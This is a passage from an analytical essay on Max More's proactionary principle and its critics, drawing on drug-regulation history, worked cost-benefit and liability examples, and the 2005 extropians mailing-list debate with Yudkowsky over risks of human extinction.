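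These figures are closer to upper limits than to estimates because they assume that every patient who could benefit would have received the drug. Kazman answered that a delay pushes back the whole spread of a drug, so without the review misoprostol would have reached any given level of use nine and a half months earlier. He is right, but this gives the full figure only if every patient who could benefit eventually receives the drug. For misoprostol, he also applied a reported reduction in ulcers directly to deaths.

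Kazman also did not subtract the lives that reviews save, though he discussed thalidomide. The drug went on sale in Germany as a sedative in 1957 and reached more than 40 countries before doctors connected it with severe birth defects. The United States largely escaped because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up the American application while she looked into reports of nerve damage. Kazman pointed out that she did this under a 1938 law that already required proof of safety. In 1962 Congress responded to thalidomide by also requiring proof that drugs work, and within five years the average review had lengthened from seven months to thirty. This seems a better argument than the death counts, because it compares slow reviews with faster ones and does not assume that reviews are useless.

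Later research supports him on speed. Congress passed laws that required quicker reviews in exchange for fees from drug companies. The economist Tomas Philipson and his co-authors estimated that the quicker reviews were worth $18–31 billion to society, and that the reduced safety cost at most $5.6–16.6 billion. Even the lowest benefit and the highest cost leave a gain of $1.4 billion. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, also concluded that the FDA worries far too much about approving bad drugs compared with rejecting good ones. A reader could accept all this and still want drug companies to prove safety first. Kazman himself proposed that the FDA keep reviewing drugs, but that doctors be allowed to prescribe unapproved ones if they were clearly labelled as unapproved.

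More's own strongest example was a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea and by his figures was killing 600,000 children a year. The first such vaccine, RotaShield, went on sale in 1998, and the manufacturer withdrew it nine months later because it seemed to cause a bowel obstruction in a few infants. More cited a report by US government scientists that put the risk at one extra obstruction for every 32,000 infants vaccinated. He also wrote that rotavirus killed one child in 250 in the developing world. On those figures, 128 of every 32,000 unvaccinated children there would die of the disease. The vaccine would have been well worth using in those countries even if it had prevented only a tenth of those deaths and every obstruction had been fatal.

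In the United States, where hospitals could treat the disease, the balance was presumably much closer, and Americans made the decision. More's conclusion that it had "killed millions of children" is still hard to accept. At the death rate he uses, rotavirus would have killed about three million children in the five years the world went without a vaccine, and no company could have got a new vaccine to nearly all of them.

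### Safety by trial and error

Kazman's argument is about benefits that arrive late. Wildavsky's is more surprising, because he thought that too much caution leaves people less safe.

In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* dated 1 April 1979, Wildavsky (1979) defended his earlier article, "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". The nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had broken down a few days before. He argued that engineers make things safe by building them, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it, since first models are rarely reliable. If nobody may try anything without a guarantee against error, there are fewer mistakes to learn from, and the faults in existing technology remain. He thought the steam engine would never have met that requirement.

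The guarantee is also very expensive to provide. To prove that no harm will occur, a company has to rule out an endless list of hypothetical dangers. Only large organisations can afford this, so small competitors drop out and society comes to depend on a few big systems. Unexpected failures may then be rarer, but each one does more damage because there are fewer alternatives and less money left to deal with it. Wildavsky preferred variety, with several sources of energy at once, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the industry.

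Wildavsky called the two approaches anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting a harm and preventing it, and resilience means recovering from harms after they occur. *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article under his name and that of Adam Wildavsky, a software engineer, explains that anticipation requires officials to know what kind of harm to expect, how probable it is, and whether a remedy exists that won't make things worse. Resilience requires much less foresight but a lot of general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and organisation, that people can use whatever happens. This explains why More and Kazman kept returning to economic growth, since wealth helps people deal with dangers that nobody predicted.

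Wildavsky thought people should sometimes act before an accident happens. In the 1979 letter he wrote that the choice was a matter of balance, and that leaving everything to resilience would overload a society's ability to respond. He wanted to guard against "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils and deal with the rest as they came. The publisher's summary of his book *Searching for Safety* also says he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Because he wrote "or" in the letter, his rule would cover the rare but very large disasters that More's threshold for restrictions can exclude.

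In More's version of the argument, people learn "by acting". His example was gene therapy. In 1999 a patient died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, and More blamed the FDA's response for setting the whole field back by years. He thought the agency could have demanded better-informed consent or extra safeguards and let the research continue. In his view a halt is worst in a poorly understood field, because it prolongs the ignorance that led to the halt.

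This depends on the kind of halt. The FDA could stop sales of a drug while scientists kept testing it, and they might learn more from a controlled trial than from scattered use. It also depends on whether people can detect mistakes. An aeroplane crash is obvious, and investigators can usually find the cause. But if a chemical slightly raises the rate of a common disease twenty years later, people may never notice, in which case they learn nothing from having used it.

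### Kurzweil and the cost of having no defences

In his statement for the 2004 summit, Kurzweil added a harm that neither Kazman nor Wildavsky had described in quite this way. He thought people who wanted to abandon whole technologies were picturing future dangers "as if they were released on today's unprepared world". He argued that defences would improve along with the threats. If somebody released "gray goo", there would also be "blue goo", police nanomachines to fight it. Researchers would draw on the same knowledge for both, so giving up the field was the surest way to have no defence. On this view, a ban delays cures and can also leave people more exposed to the danger that prompted it.

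Kurzweil favored some safeguards. He praised a design by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle in which a self-copying machine must fetch its copying instructions from a secure server, so it cannot multiply on its own. But he regarded nanotechnology as the natural result of thousands of projects to make things smaller, with nobody in charge, and thought only a totalitarian government could stop them all.

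A few months earlier, the law professor Glenn Reynolds had described the practical problems with a ban on nanotechnology research in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003). He argued that a ban would be hard to define, easy to evade with homemade microscopes, and bureaucratic enough to slow down neighbouring fields. Worst of all, it would have to be perfect, because a ban that stopped 99.999% of the research would leave the rest to rogue states, which would then have a monopoly. He did allow that a moratorium on particular aspects of nanotechnology might make sense one day, as one had in the early years of genetic engineering.

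Kurzweil's argument works only if defence keeps pace with attack. He cited software viruses, but software companies can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, and nobody can do that for human bodies. In *Which Future?*, a talk on dangerous technologies, Michael Nielsen (2026) argued that new threats appear at the speed of technology, while defending against them often takes society-wide efforts that move at the speed of institutions. He also noted that starting a fire is much easier than defending against one.

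Reynolds's article also reports evidence against More's third charge. In 2001 Bill Joy told a newspaper that perhaps scientists should stop manipulating genes even if gene therapy might save a child from incurable cancer, and said, "I could imagine letting someone suffer to protect the group." Joy, the most prominent advocate of relinquishment, therefore recognized that his proposal would have victims, but thought the danger justified it. More could still argue that Joy weighed the harms wrongly, but not that he ignored the harms of relinquishment.

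### An invented example

A hypothetical drug shows how such a sum works. If the drug is good, it will save 10,000 lives a year, but if it has a hidden defect, releasing it now would kill 200,000 people in all. Regulators can release it today or impose a three-year moratorium, after which tests will show for certain whether it has the defect. They will then release it if it is good and ban it permanently if not.

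The moratorium loses 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 lives if the drug is good and saves 200,000 if it is bad. If *p* is the chance that the drug is bad, the moratorium is expected to save 200,000 × *p* lives and lose 30,000 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 30,000 / 230,000, or about 13%, so the moratorium is expected to save more lives than it loses only if the chance of a defect is higher than that.

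An official who ignored the 30,000 would impose the moratorium no matter how small the danger. At a 5% chance of a defect this would be a serious mistake, since releasing the drug would lead to 10,000 expected deaths and waiting would lead to 28,500. To that extent More is clearly right, and anyone who cares about the people a drug might kill should also care about those it might save.

Now suppose doctors would notice the defect and regulators would withdraw the drug after 20,000 deaths. The benefits, the tests and the chance of a defect have not changed, but the moratorium now saves only 20,000 lives if the drug is bad. The threshold becomes 30,000 / 50,000, or 60%. Outrageous as it sounds, on these figures regulators should release a drug that is more likely than not to be dangerous, as long as the chance is below 60%.

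| Version of the example | Lives the moratorium saves if the drug is bad | Lives it costs if the drug is good | Moratorium worth it above |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | 200,000 | 30,000 | 13% |
| Moratorium lasts one year | 200,000 | 10,000 | 5% |
| Tests detect a defect only one time in four | 50,000 | 30,000 | 38% |
| Regulators withdraw a bad drug after 20,000 deaths | 20,000 | 30,000 | 60% |
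| Regulators withdraw a bad drug after 2,000 deaths | 2,000 | 30,000 | 94% |

The principle counts the benefits lost during a moratorium as a harm, to be weighed against the danger of going ahead. Quick correction of mistakes is the main reason this comparison so often favours More's position. If correction is slow or impossible, the same comparison favours waiting even when the danger is fairly unlikely. Mistakes can take a long time to correct. Thalidomide stayed on sale for four years although the injuries it caused were unusual and easy to see, and refiners added lead to petrol for about seventy years.

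The burden of proof matters less than More's texts suggest. If everyone agrees that the chance of a defect is 20%, the moratorium is worth it in the first version, whoever has to prove what. If expert estimates run from 5% to 30%, the evidence is inconclusive because the 13% threshold lies inside that range, and the burden of proof decides whether the drug is sold. More's rule would allow the sale, and the Wingspread statement would not. But if doctors would catch the defect after 20,000 deaths, the threshold is 60%, above all the estimates, and an official who counted both kinds of death would release the drug whoever bore the burden.

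Illegal use weakens the case for a moratorium less than one might expect. If a third of patients get the drug on the black market anyway, the moratorium saves a third fewer lives when the drug is bad and causes a third fewer deaths when it is good, so the threshold stays at 13%. Kurzweil's argument therefore needs his further claim that underground developers are the least responsible ones. Reynolds's case is different because one rogue project with a self-copying machine could do all the damage, so a moratorium that missed it would lead to deaths without preventing any.

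### Does More attack the real principle?

In both the 2004 and 2005 texts, More presented an "alternative formulation" of the precautionary principle alongside the Wingspread statement. This version would forbid any new technology unless somebody can "scientifically prove that no harm to health or environment will result". He gave no source for it, but it closely resembles Kazman's description of the principle in *Better Never?*, so it seems to be an opponent's paraphrase. The charge that the principle ignores benefits fits this wording but hardly fits the Rio Declaration, which calls for "cost-effective" measures.

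Defenders of precaution have complained about such paraphrases for years. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* accused the newspaper of misstating the precautionary principle to "shoot down a straw man". Todt and Lujan (2014) examined several interpretations of the principle and found that science is crucial to all of them and that none necessarily paralyses innovation.

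By 2010 More had a decent reply. He called the mildest form of the precautionary principle "entirely reasonable" but objected that it gives hardly any guidance, because permitting a technology and restricting one are both decisions under uncertainty. He could also point to Brazil, where a judge relied on an interpretation of the mild Rio text in 1998, and genetically modified crops were then illegal throughout the country. The wording is at fault for being too vague to stop an official who wants to go further, but that doesn't support More's larger claim that every version is skewed against progress. A judge could presumably stretch the word "significant" in More's principle just as far.

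### Inventions that More left out

In the *Perils* chapter, More expanded his short list of inventions that precaution would have prevented. The new list runs from the aeroplane to X-rays and includes knives, railways and the periodic table. Some entries support him. Penicillin turned out to be toxic to guinea pigs, and more cautious researchers might never have tried it on a person. But the dangers of many others were never in doubt. More wrote that aeroplanes cause harm "without doubt", which leaves no scientific uncertainty for the precautionary principle to deal with. He also mistakenly called Salk's polio vaccine a live culture, when Salk had used killed virus.

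The longer list is also as one-sided as the short one. Besides leaded petrol and asbestos, Nielsen names DDT and CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, as inventions that did harm. Their developers meant to help people, and objections got little attention because the benefits seemed so large. He thinks millions suffered as a result. More lists DDT as a triumph over malaria and Nielsen lists it as a mistake, and both are partly right. A rule that allowed people to use it against mosquitoes indoors but not on fields would satisfy most of the concerns behind both views. The Center for Progressive Reform adds that the United States could have taken decades longer to remove lead from petrol if officials had waited for a cost-benefit analysis to justify doing so.

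More noted that American regulators had been stricter than European ones about lead in petrol and had banned CFCs in aerosols in 1977, several years before most of Europe did. He thought such precaution was "sometimes quite sensibly" applied, and said he was not arguing that "precautionary restrictions are never justified". His best answer to these cases is probably that nobody can tell at the outset whether an invention will turn out like penicillin or like asbestos, so a rule strict enough to stop asbestos at the start would stop penicillin too. He could add that people did eventually correct the mistakes, but the harm from a mistake depends on how soon people correct it, and with lead they took most of a century.

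### Does he count innovation twice?

Max More asked decision makers to count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms. He also put the burden of proof on anyone who wants a restriction, and asked them to give people's freedom to innovate "high priority". Once lost benefits are counted, it is hard to see why innovation should also get these advantages.

In the first version of the invented drug, there is a 20% chance of a defect, so the moratorium can be expected to save 40,000 lives and cause 24,000 deaths, a net saving of 16,000 lives. Suppose a regulator takes the presumption for innovation seriously and requires a restriction to do at least twice as much good as harm. The moratorium would have to save 48,000 lives to pass, so the regulator releases the drug. The expected result is a net loss of 16,000 lives, and the people who died because of the presumption would be as real as Kazman's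 patients.

More could reply that the presumption only breaks ties. It would then matter only when the evidence is inconclusive, and would not affect the case above, where the probability is known. Neither the 2004 nor the 2005 text describes it that way. He could also say that nobody ever manages a full count. Officials can estimate the deaths a delayed drug would have prevented, but not the later inventions it would have led to, and regulators have reason to underestimate both. A presumption for innovation would roughly make up for what they miss. This argument is fair when applied to the FDA as Schmidt described it. It is weaker for a product like asbestos, because the people who stood to gain from selling it were organised and well informed, while the people it would kill did not yet know they were in danger.

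## Who took the principle up, and is it more than cost-benefit analysis?

### Caplan and Kelly

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, recommended More's essay in a short 2007 post for Econlib, an economics website. He had already defended "blanket skepticism" about supposedly impending disasters, and he most liked the clauses on triage, on treating natural and technological risks alike, and on the order of priorities. He thought the whole essay rested on opportunity cost, the benefits people give up by not taking a course of action.

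Opportunity cost is a standard idea in introductory economics, so this praise doesn't show what More's principle adds. If his main point is that officials should count what people lose when something is restricted, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already do that. One of Caplan's readers, who signed as conchis, argued that More's order of priorities could be dangerously misleading without the words "ceteris paribus" (other things being equal). With them, the order matters only when two threats are otherwise about equally bad.

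Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, the magazine that had printed Joy's essay, was more interested in trial and error. In *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, a post on his website The Technium, he argued that tests before release show only a technology's direct effects. People worried that the first cars' engines would blow up or their brakes would fail, but smog, long commutes and the danger to everyone outside the car became serious only once huge numbers of people were driving. He concluded that people should try out a new idea immediately and keep testing it for as long as anyone uses it.

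This is a bolder position than that of More, who wanted people to assess a technology before releasing it, and Kelly admitted that More might not recognise the result. The car is also a poor example to support the method. By the time the smog was obvious, people had built suburbs that were hard to live in without a car. If a technology's worst effects appear only once it is in use nearly everywhere, people will discover their mistakes when they are hardest to correct.

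Kelly proposed finding better uses for troublesome technologies, such as moving DDT from crops to the walls of houses in malarial countries. He thought bans only push a technology somewhere else, as bans on genetically modified crops had done. That may be true, but people who don't want a technology near them might be satisfied with that.

Kelly reduced More's ten components to five "Pro-Actions", including quick payment for actual harm and redirecting technologies instead of prohibiting them. The 2013 version of More's principle also has five "Pro-Actions" with much the same content, so More seems to have borrowed Kelly's summary.

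### Fuller's proactionary state

Steve Fuller, a professor of social epistemology at the University of Warwick, did more than anyone else to bring the principle into academic debate. *The Proactionary Imperative*, his 2014 book with the Warwick lawyer Veronika Lipińska, turned it into a political programme. In a Breakthrough Institute interview, *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, he described precaution as the doctor's oath to do no harm, extended to the entire environment, and proaction as closer to "No pain, no gain". Proaction's supporters, he said, see risk as an opportunity, accept that some people will get hurt, and think about how to compensate them.

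Fuller expected attitudes to risk to replace left and right as the main divide in politics, with "up-wingers" who embrace risk opposing "down-wingers" who avoid it. The up-wingers would include both libertarians and technocrats, despite their opposing views of the state. Such an alliance may form around particular technologies, but an example from Holbrook and Briggle counts against a lasting divide. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is precautionary about fracking for gas and proactionary about solar and wind power. Similarly, a libertarian might favour fracking in general but want precaution when the drilling threatens his own land. Both have opinions about particular technologies more than a general attitude to risk.

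Fuller agrees with More on the burden of proof. He would make the proactionary principle the general rule and allow precaution as an exception that its supporters have to justify, which he considers roughly the opposite of European Union law. They disagree about the role of the state. More had distrusted planners since the 1990s, and when he wrote about regulatory agencies in 2006 he added the proviso "if involved". Fuller wants government to lead. His models are the American Progressive movement, the New Deal and Lyndon Johnson's Great Society of the 1960s, when the federal government openly experimented on its own population, for example by bussing children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to mix classes and races.

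Fuller thinks the welfare state was originally meant to improve people and later settled for protecting them. In *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State* (2014), he offered the centre-left his alternative. The essay appeared in a handbook from Policy Network, a think tank headed by Peter Mandelson, one of the architects of Britain's New Labour. As Holbrook and Briggle describe the scheme, the state would reward people for taking risks, look after those who were harmed, and prevent corporations from running it for profit. The extropians, by contrast, wanted progress to come from voluntary experiments with nobody in charge.

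Fuller and Lipińska call part of their programme eugenics, though they reject both the old coercive kind and a free market in "designer babies". Fuller worried about people who choose to remain unenhanced, and said that what happens to them deserves the most attention.

Fuller also differs from More on bias. More wanted decision makers to correct for it, while Fuller suggested that errors might cancel out. His example was large engineering projects, whose backers overestimate the benefits and underestimate the costs, but both of those errors favor building. Fuller was pleased that such projects get finished when accurate estimates might have stopped them. However, a project that accurate estimates would have stopped may well have been a waste of money. Some will succeed through luck or unforeseen uses, though it's hard to see why a government should rely on that.

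Like More, Fuller thinks restrictions deprive people of knowledge. In *The Proactionary Principle*, an article first published on a *Guardian* blog, he argued that much of the groundbreaking research done on humans and other mammals before about 1980 would face serious objections from today's ethics boards. He described seasteading as one way around them. Ships with laboratories would float just outside the territorial waters of countries such as the United States, and vetted people would sign private contracts to run or take part in experiments too risky for ordinary approval. Fuller insisted that the researchers publish all the results, good or bad.

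Consent is a strong argument when the volunteer bears the risk. A dying person who wants to try an unproven treatment has a good claim to be left alone. But if the experiment involves a contagious virus, the contracts signed by everyone on the ship don't cover people on shore. Consent also fits badly with Fuller's other model, since the children on Johnson's buses hadn't signed any contract.

### Thierer and Andreessen

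Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who has worked at several free-market think tanks, reached nearly the same rule as More by a different route. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) argued that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that anyone who favours precautionary regulation must explain why it is necessary. Following Vint Cerf, one of the Internet's designers, he credited this freedom for the Internet's economic benefits. Commercial use of the network had once been illegal, and Thierer quoted a 1982 Massachusetts Institute of Technology handbook that warned students that sending e-mail for profit over the ARPAnet, the Internet's predecessor, was "both anti-social and illegal". After the restrictions ended in the early 1990s, online shops, search engines and much else appeared within a few years.

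Thierer therefore had a clear case of a rule whose harm nobody noticed until the rule was gone. But the Internet is also about the easiest place to learn from mistakes, because a company can fix a bad website overnight and the site's failure seldom injures anyone. Thierer wanted the same default for drones, smart cars and home genetic tests, where mistakes can be more serious.

Thierer set out the whole argument in his preface without mentioning More, but he later cited him. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a draft chapter published by the Technology Liberation Front, he quoted More's definition, recommended the proactionary principle as the general default for AI, and described permissionless innovation as "another name for the same idea". He also quoted Wildavsky and Kelly, so he and More shared some influences. He made exceptions for harms that are highly probable, irreversible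 or catastrophic, among others, and supported precaution for autonomous weapons.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen shares More's conclusion but never mentions him or the proactionary principle. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) lists the precautionary principle among his enemies, calls it "deeply immoral", and claims it would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire. He also describes deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented as a form of murder, which is very close to More's complaint about moratoriums. In place of references, he gives a list of "patron saints" that includes Kelly and Kurzweil, so he may have absorbed some of More's ideas secondhand.

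The manifesto also leaves out most of what More asked for. Andreessen listed "risk management" and "existential risk" as part of a campaign of demoralisation, whereas More's ten components are mostly instructions for managing risk. Andreessen's claim that people invented the precautionary principle to stop civilian nuclear power is also doubtful, since the principle came from German air-pollution law. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) sensibly argued that his case would have been powerful if he had stopped after describing the lives AI could save.

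Officials were slower to take an interest. Holbrook and Briggle noted in 2013 that no official policy cited the proactionary principle, while the precautionary principle appeared throughout environmental law.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had meanwhile attacked precaution from a position closer to mainstream economics. He considered a strong version, which requires officials to regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. Under this rule, a government must forbid a nuclear reactor because it might melt down. But without the reactor, the country will burn more coal, and the smoke may kill people, so the government must forbid that too. Going without electricity would also be dangerous. Since every option carries some possible risk, the rule prohibits all of them, including the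 regulation it requires. Sunstein also used slow drug approval as an example, and concluded that the strong principle was incoherent.

He thought the weak versions were trivial, because everybody accepts that a lack of absolute proof is no excuse for doing nothing. He therefore favoured a form of cost-benefit analysis, in which officials estimate the gains and losses of each option, usually in money, and choose the one with the best balance. He kept a separate precautionary rule for catastrophes.

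According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall replied that Sunstein had attacked a straw man. Sunstein's argument works only if any risk at all triggers the principle and the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. But most versions apply only to severe dangers, and one of the two risks is often much worse than the other. Daniel Steel replied that the weak versions are not trivial, since governments have repeatedly used lack of proof as a reason for delay.

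Randall is right about most versions, but the Wingspread statement sets no minimum level of harm, so Sunstein's argument applies to it much more strongly than to the Rio Declaration. The argument applies least to European practice, because the European Commission's 2000 guidelines require officials who invoke the principle to act proportionately, treat similar products alike and examine costs and benefits. Officials who follow these guidelines already do much of what More accused them of neglecting.

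### What More adds

Several of More's clauses would be redundant for an official already doing an honest cost-benefit analysis. Such an official counts lost benefits, gives deaths from natural and synthetic toxins the same weight, and avoids spending $10 million to prevent $1 million of damage. These clauses add nothing to the theory of cost-benefit analysis, but they may still be useful reminders, because regulators have reasons to overlook patients who died waiting for a treatment.

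The presumption for innovation adds something to cost-benefit analysis because it determines what is allowed until the analysis is finished. In Robohub's *Problems with precautionary principle-minded tech regulation & a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), Thierer wanted innovation allowed unless a thorough benefit-cost analysis had shown a clear need for restraint. Suppose the analysis of a new pesticide takes three years and costs $5 million. Thierer's rule would keep the pesticide on sale during that time and make its critics pay for the analysis, whereas the Wingspread statement would keep it off the market and make the manufacturer pay. Both sides could accept the finished analysis and still disagree about whether the pesticide should have been sold in the meantime.

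Thierer's best evidence for putting innovation first is a 2017 survey by the consultants Deloitte, who found that 68% of American federal regulations had never been updated and another 17% had been updated only once. Some of those rules presumably needed no changes, but a "temporary" restriction could easily last for decades. Popular products are also hard to remove, as the history of leaded petrol shows, and by then companies are making money from them, so neither default is as easy to reverse as its supporters suggest.

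A regulatory sandbox, which lets a company try a product on a limited scale under supervision, avoids some of this difficulty. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, a paper on AI governance, makes a formal argument for sandboxes by reconciling weak forms of both principles. Sandboxes are useful if harm appears early and on a small scale, but they would not have revealed Kelly's traffic jams.

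More also adds to cost-benefit analysis by ranking proven threats above hypothetical ones. That analysis already gives an unlikely harm less weight, so ranking it lower again because it is hypothetical discounts it twice. The German philosopher Hans Jonas proposed the opposite, a "heuristic of fear" that gives pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. John Harris and Søren Holm objected that anyone who systematically discounts evidence on one side will end up with distorted beliefs about the world. Their objection seems sound, and it applies to More as much as to Jonas.

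More's defenders could say that forecasts of disaster are less reliable than they look, so the extra discount only corrects for this. Fuller joked that if a scientific model predicts the end of the world in 50 years, the model itself will be gone in 25. But its replacement might predict the end in 30 years. If predictions of disaster have a poor record, that would justify the official using a lower probability for the next one in the analysis, but not adopting a separate rule.

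The value More puts on freedom is harder to fit into cost-benefit analysis. Thierer told the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* that permissionless innovation is "just about freedom". An economist can measure the value of freedom by asking what people would pay for it, but someone who considers it a right will not accept that valuation. This explains how More could write, in his answer to Joy, that relinquishment might be the wrong choice even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, a conclusion he could not have reached by calculating lives saved.

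People who value freedom as highly as More does can still support precaution. Liberals usually hold that a government may restrict someone's liberty only to prevent harm to others. Petrenko and McArthur extend this rule to uncertain harms that are severe and scientifically plausible. On their view, a government may stop a factory owner from trying a new process that might poison the neighbours. More's appeal to freedom is therefore most persuasive for risks people take with their own bodies, such as those of life-extension drugs, which the extropians cared about most.

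The philosopher Stephen John distinguishes harming people from failing to benefit them. He argues that a government's duty not to harm its population is stronger than its duty to do good, so a regulatory decision that injures people is worse than one that deprives them of a benefit. If he is right, More was wrong to count lost benefits as fully as direct harms.

More could give a good answer. A lifeguard who stops another swimmer from saving a drowning man does something worse than a lifeguard who stays on the beach and doesn't help. A regulator who bans a useful drug is like the lifeguard who stops the swimmer, because a company wanted to sell the drug and patients wanted to take it. The comparison is much weaker for a product that also injures bystanders, who never agreed to the risk.

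### Who bears the risk

Holbrook and Briggle used the history of fracking to discuss the principle. In 1947 engineers from the Stanolind oil company pumped 1,000 gallons of thickened petrol into a Kansas gas well. The results were unimpressive, but the engineers had some reason to continue because earlier experiments with acid had looked promising. In 1949 companies treated 332 wells, and production rose by 75% on average. By 2010 there had been 2.5 million treatments worldwide.

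The engineers knew enough to justify a gamble on how much gas the wells would produce, but they had not asked what the chemicals would do to groundwater or where the water would come from. Holbrook and Briggle argue that how much people want to know before anyone acts depends on what they stand to gain or lose. The company gets the extra gas and doesn't suffer all the harm from contamination, so it favours acting now and fixing problems later. A family that drinks from a nearby well would rather have those questions answered first.

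The two principles therefore differ over when to gather evidence and who should pay for it. Advocates of precaution aim to turn uncertainty into a measurable risk before anyone acts, while advocates of proaction treat the policy itself as an experiment. But people can also use either principle to disguise their own interests. An environmentalist's worst outcome is pollution and an investor's is a poor return, so both can call themselves precautionary while demanding opposite decisions.

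Holbrook and Briggle would therefore replace the burden of proof with a "burden of risk". For each technology, supporters and opponents would discuss who must reduce the uncertainty, who should bear which possible harms, and who will repair the damage. These questions are better than More's, because his clauses require officials to count every effect but barely address who bears it. But participants such as a family with a well and a company with a drilling lease may not agree. Someone then has to decide, and will need a default for inconclusive evidence, which the burden of proof provided.

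Cost-benefit analysis has the same weakness. Hansson, who devised the example of the dying lake, objects that it adds up gains and losses regardless of who has them or whether people chose the risk. The philosopher Simon Caney makes a similar complaint about climate change, where the benefits of carrying on as usual go mostly to the rich and the worst dangers fall on the poor.

Suppose a gas well will earn a company $20 million but has a one in ten chance of ruining a town's water, which would cost the residents $150 million. The expected damage is $15 million, so cost-benefit analysis favours drilling by $5 million, even though the town would bear all the risk and get none of the gain. More's preference for compensation handles this fairly well. If the company has to pay for any damage, it still expects to make $5 million, and the residents get their money back. If the well would earn only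 $10 million, the company would expect to lose $5 million and would not drill, even without a regulator forbidding it.

All this assumes that the residents can prove who ruined their water and that the company can pay. The table shows what happens to the $10 million well under different arrangements.

| Who pays if the water goes bad | Company's expected gain | Does it drill? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody compensates the town | $10 million | Yes |
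| A company that can afford $150 million | −$5 million | No |
| A company that can afford only $20 million | $8 million | Yes |
| An insurer, if the law requires full cover | −$5 million or worse | No |
| The state | $10 million | Yes |

A small company drills because it can lose no more than it has. Compulsory insurance solves this, but it is also a condition the company must meet before it starts, and the insurer has to estimate the danger before there have been any accidents. The last row matches Fuller's idea of a state that looks after the injured. The town gets its money, but the company has no reason to be careful unless officials also decide which wells it may drill, and More wanted to avoid such planners.

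Liability can also stop good projects. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators capture only about 2% of the value their technologies create. Suppose a product is worth $100 million to society and has an expected harm of $5 million. A company that keeps $2 million and pays for all the harm expects to lose $3 million, so it doesn't launch the product, and everyone else loses far more than the company would have. This is a serious argument for making innovators pay for only part of the harm, but doing so undermines the promise that they will pay for the damage.

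Some opponents of precaution have drawn that conclusion for AI. An article in Reason magazine recommends Thierer's approach and quotes the researcher Jeremy Howard, who objects to making the creators of general-purpose AI models liable for what users do with them. He thinks only big businesses with large legal teams could then afford to build such models. Howard has a point about general-purpose tools, and More's own rule would allow courts to make the user pay instead of the producer. But a user who does great damage is even less likely than a drilling company to be able to pay for it. Opposing both restrictions beforehand and liability afterwards leaves the injured to bear the risk.

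Even a rich and honest company cannot compensate for every kind of harm. Jensen, another writer on the liberal case for precaution, argues that special precaution is justified for irreversible harms and for harms that money cannot fully compensate. More had some reason to agree, since he gave irreversible effects priority over transient ones, but he never said that compensation should stop being the preferred remedy for irreversible harms.

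## Does the principle work when one mistake could be final?

Max More preferred compensation to prohibition, but a company that destroyed humanity would leave nobody to compensate. Yudkowsky raised a version of this problem on the extropians' mailing list in November 2005, and it is probably the most serious objection anyone has made to the proactionary principle.

### The exchange of November 2005

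On 8 November More posted his ten-part draft to the list for comment. Hal Finney, the programmer who had made fun of Joy's proposal, thought it a much better foundation for progress than the precautionary principle, but he worried about the incentives of the people who would apply it. Company executives tend to see a big failure as the end of their careers and an equally big success as a modest gain, so they take fewer risks than their company should want. Like Kazman, Finney thought regulators had even less reason to take a risk, and he expected them to keep overestimating risks even under a neutral policy.

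As a toy example, Finney imagined regulators who shared in the benefits of the technologies they allowed and paid a penalty for the harm. He also wanted support for "idea futures", markets in which people bet on future events, as one way to improve forecasts. Both ideas are sensible for drugs and pesticides, but neither works for human extinction. Nobody would be left to collect the penalty, so the regulators would approve too much. Bostrom had already remarked in a footnote to *Existential Risks* that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since the winner could never collect.

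Yudkowsky replied to Finney that people often do risk analysis to calm their anxiety or protect themselves from blame. He had once written a careful, elaborate analysis himself, then realised that this would not stop him from being killed. He argued that anyone can do a risk analysis, because it only requires putting numbers on one's ignorance. Survival, he said, requires actual knowledge, which may be extremely hard to get, and there is no guarantee that survival is possible at all.

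A committee could carefully follow every procedure in More's draft and still approve something that kills everyone. This criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the environmental assessments that advocates of precaution ask for.

Yudkowsky then agreed with More about medicine. Humanity survives fifty-five million deaths every year, and could survive losing a thousand or even a million people to a bad drug. He therefore thought it right to weigh a drug's fatal side effects against the lives it would save, and to aim for the fewest deaths overall. He accepted, in an argument much like Kazman's, that the proactionary principle would occasionally kill a few thousand people in full public view, while the precautionary principle would silently kill many more.

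Yudkowsky objected that More's principle did not teach people the right attitude to preventing extinction, and called it "the creed of someone who can never really be hurt". He compared humanity to a person who does not age but can still die in an accident. That person is not immortal, and will live only until one of life's many dangers kills them. Yudkowsky thought humanity had lasted so long only because it had never faced a significant, recurring danger of extinction. Once such a danger exists, he argued, humanity will eventually go extinct unless the period of vulnerability is limited and short. "No existential risk can ever be realized, even once," he wrote.

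Yudkowsky's position in 2005 was some way from Wingspread's, because he wanted people to judge a risk by its effect on the total chance of survival. In *life extension advocacy plans*, a 2001 message to the same list, he had corrected a member who thought any risk to his own existence was unacceptable. Yudkowsky replied that all risk is undesirable, but that some risks are necessary because they reduce others, and that someone who can't choose between large and small risks will be "crushed by a still-hostile universe".

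Max More does not seem to have answered him on the list. The main changes in the March 2008 revision, such as an earlier date for reviewing decisions, don't meet the objection, because nobody would be left to review a decision that killed everyone.

### Learning needs survivors

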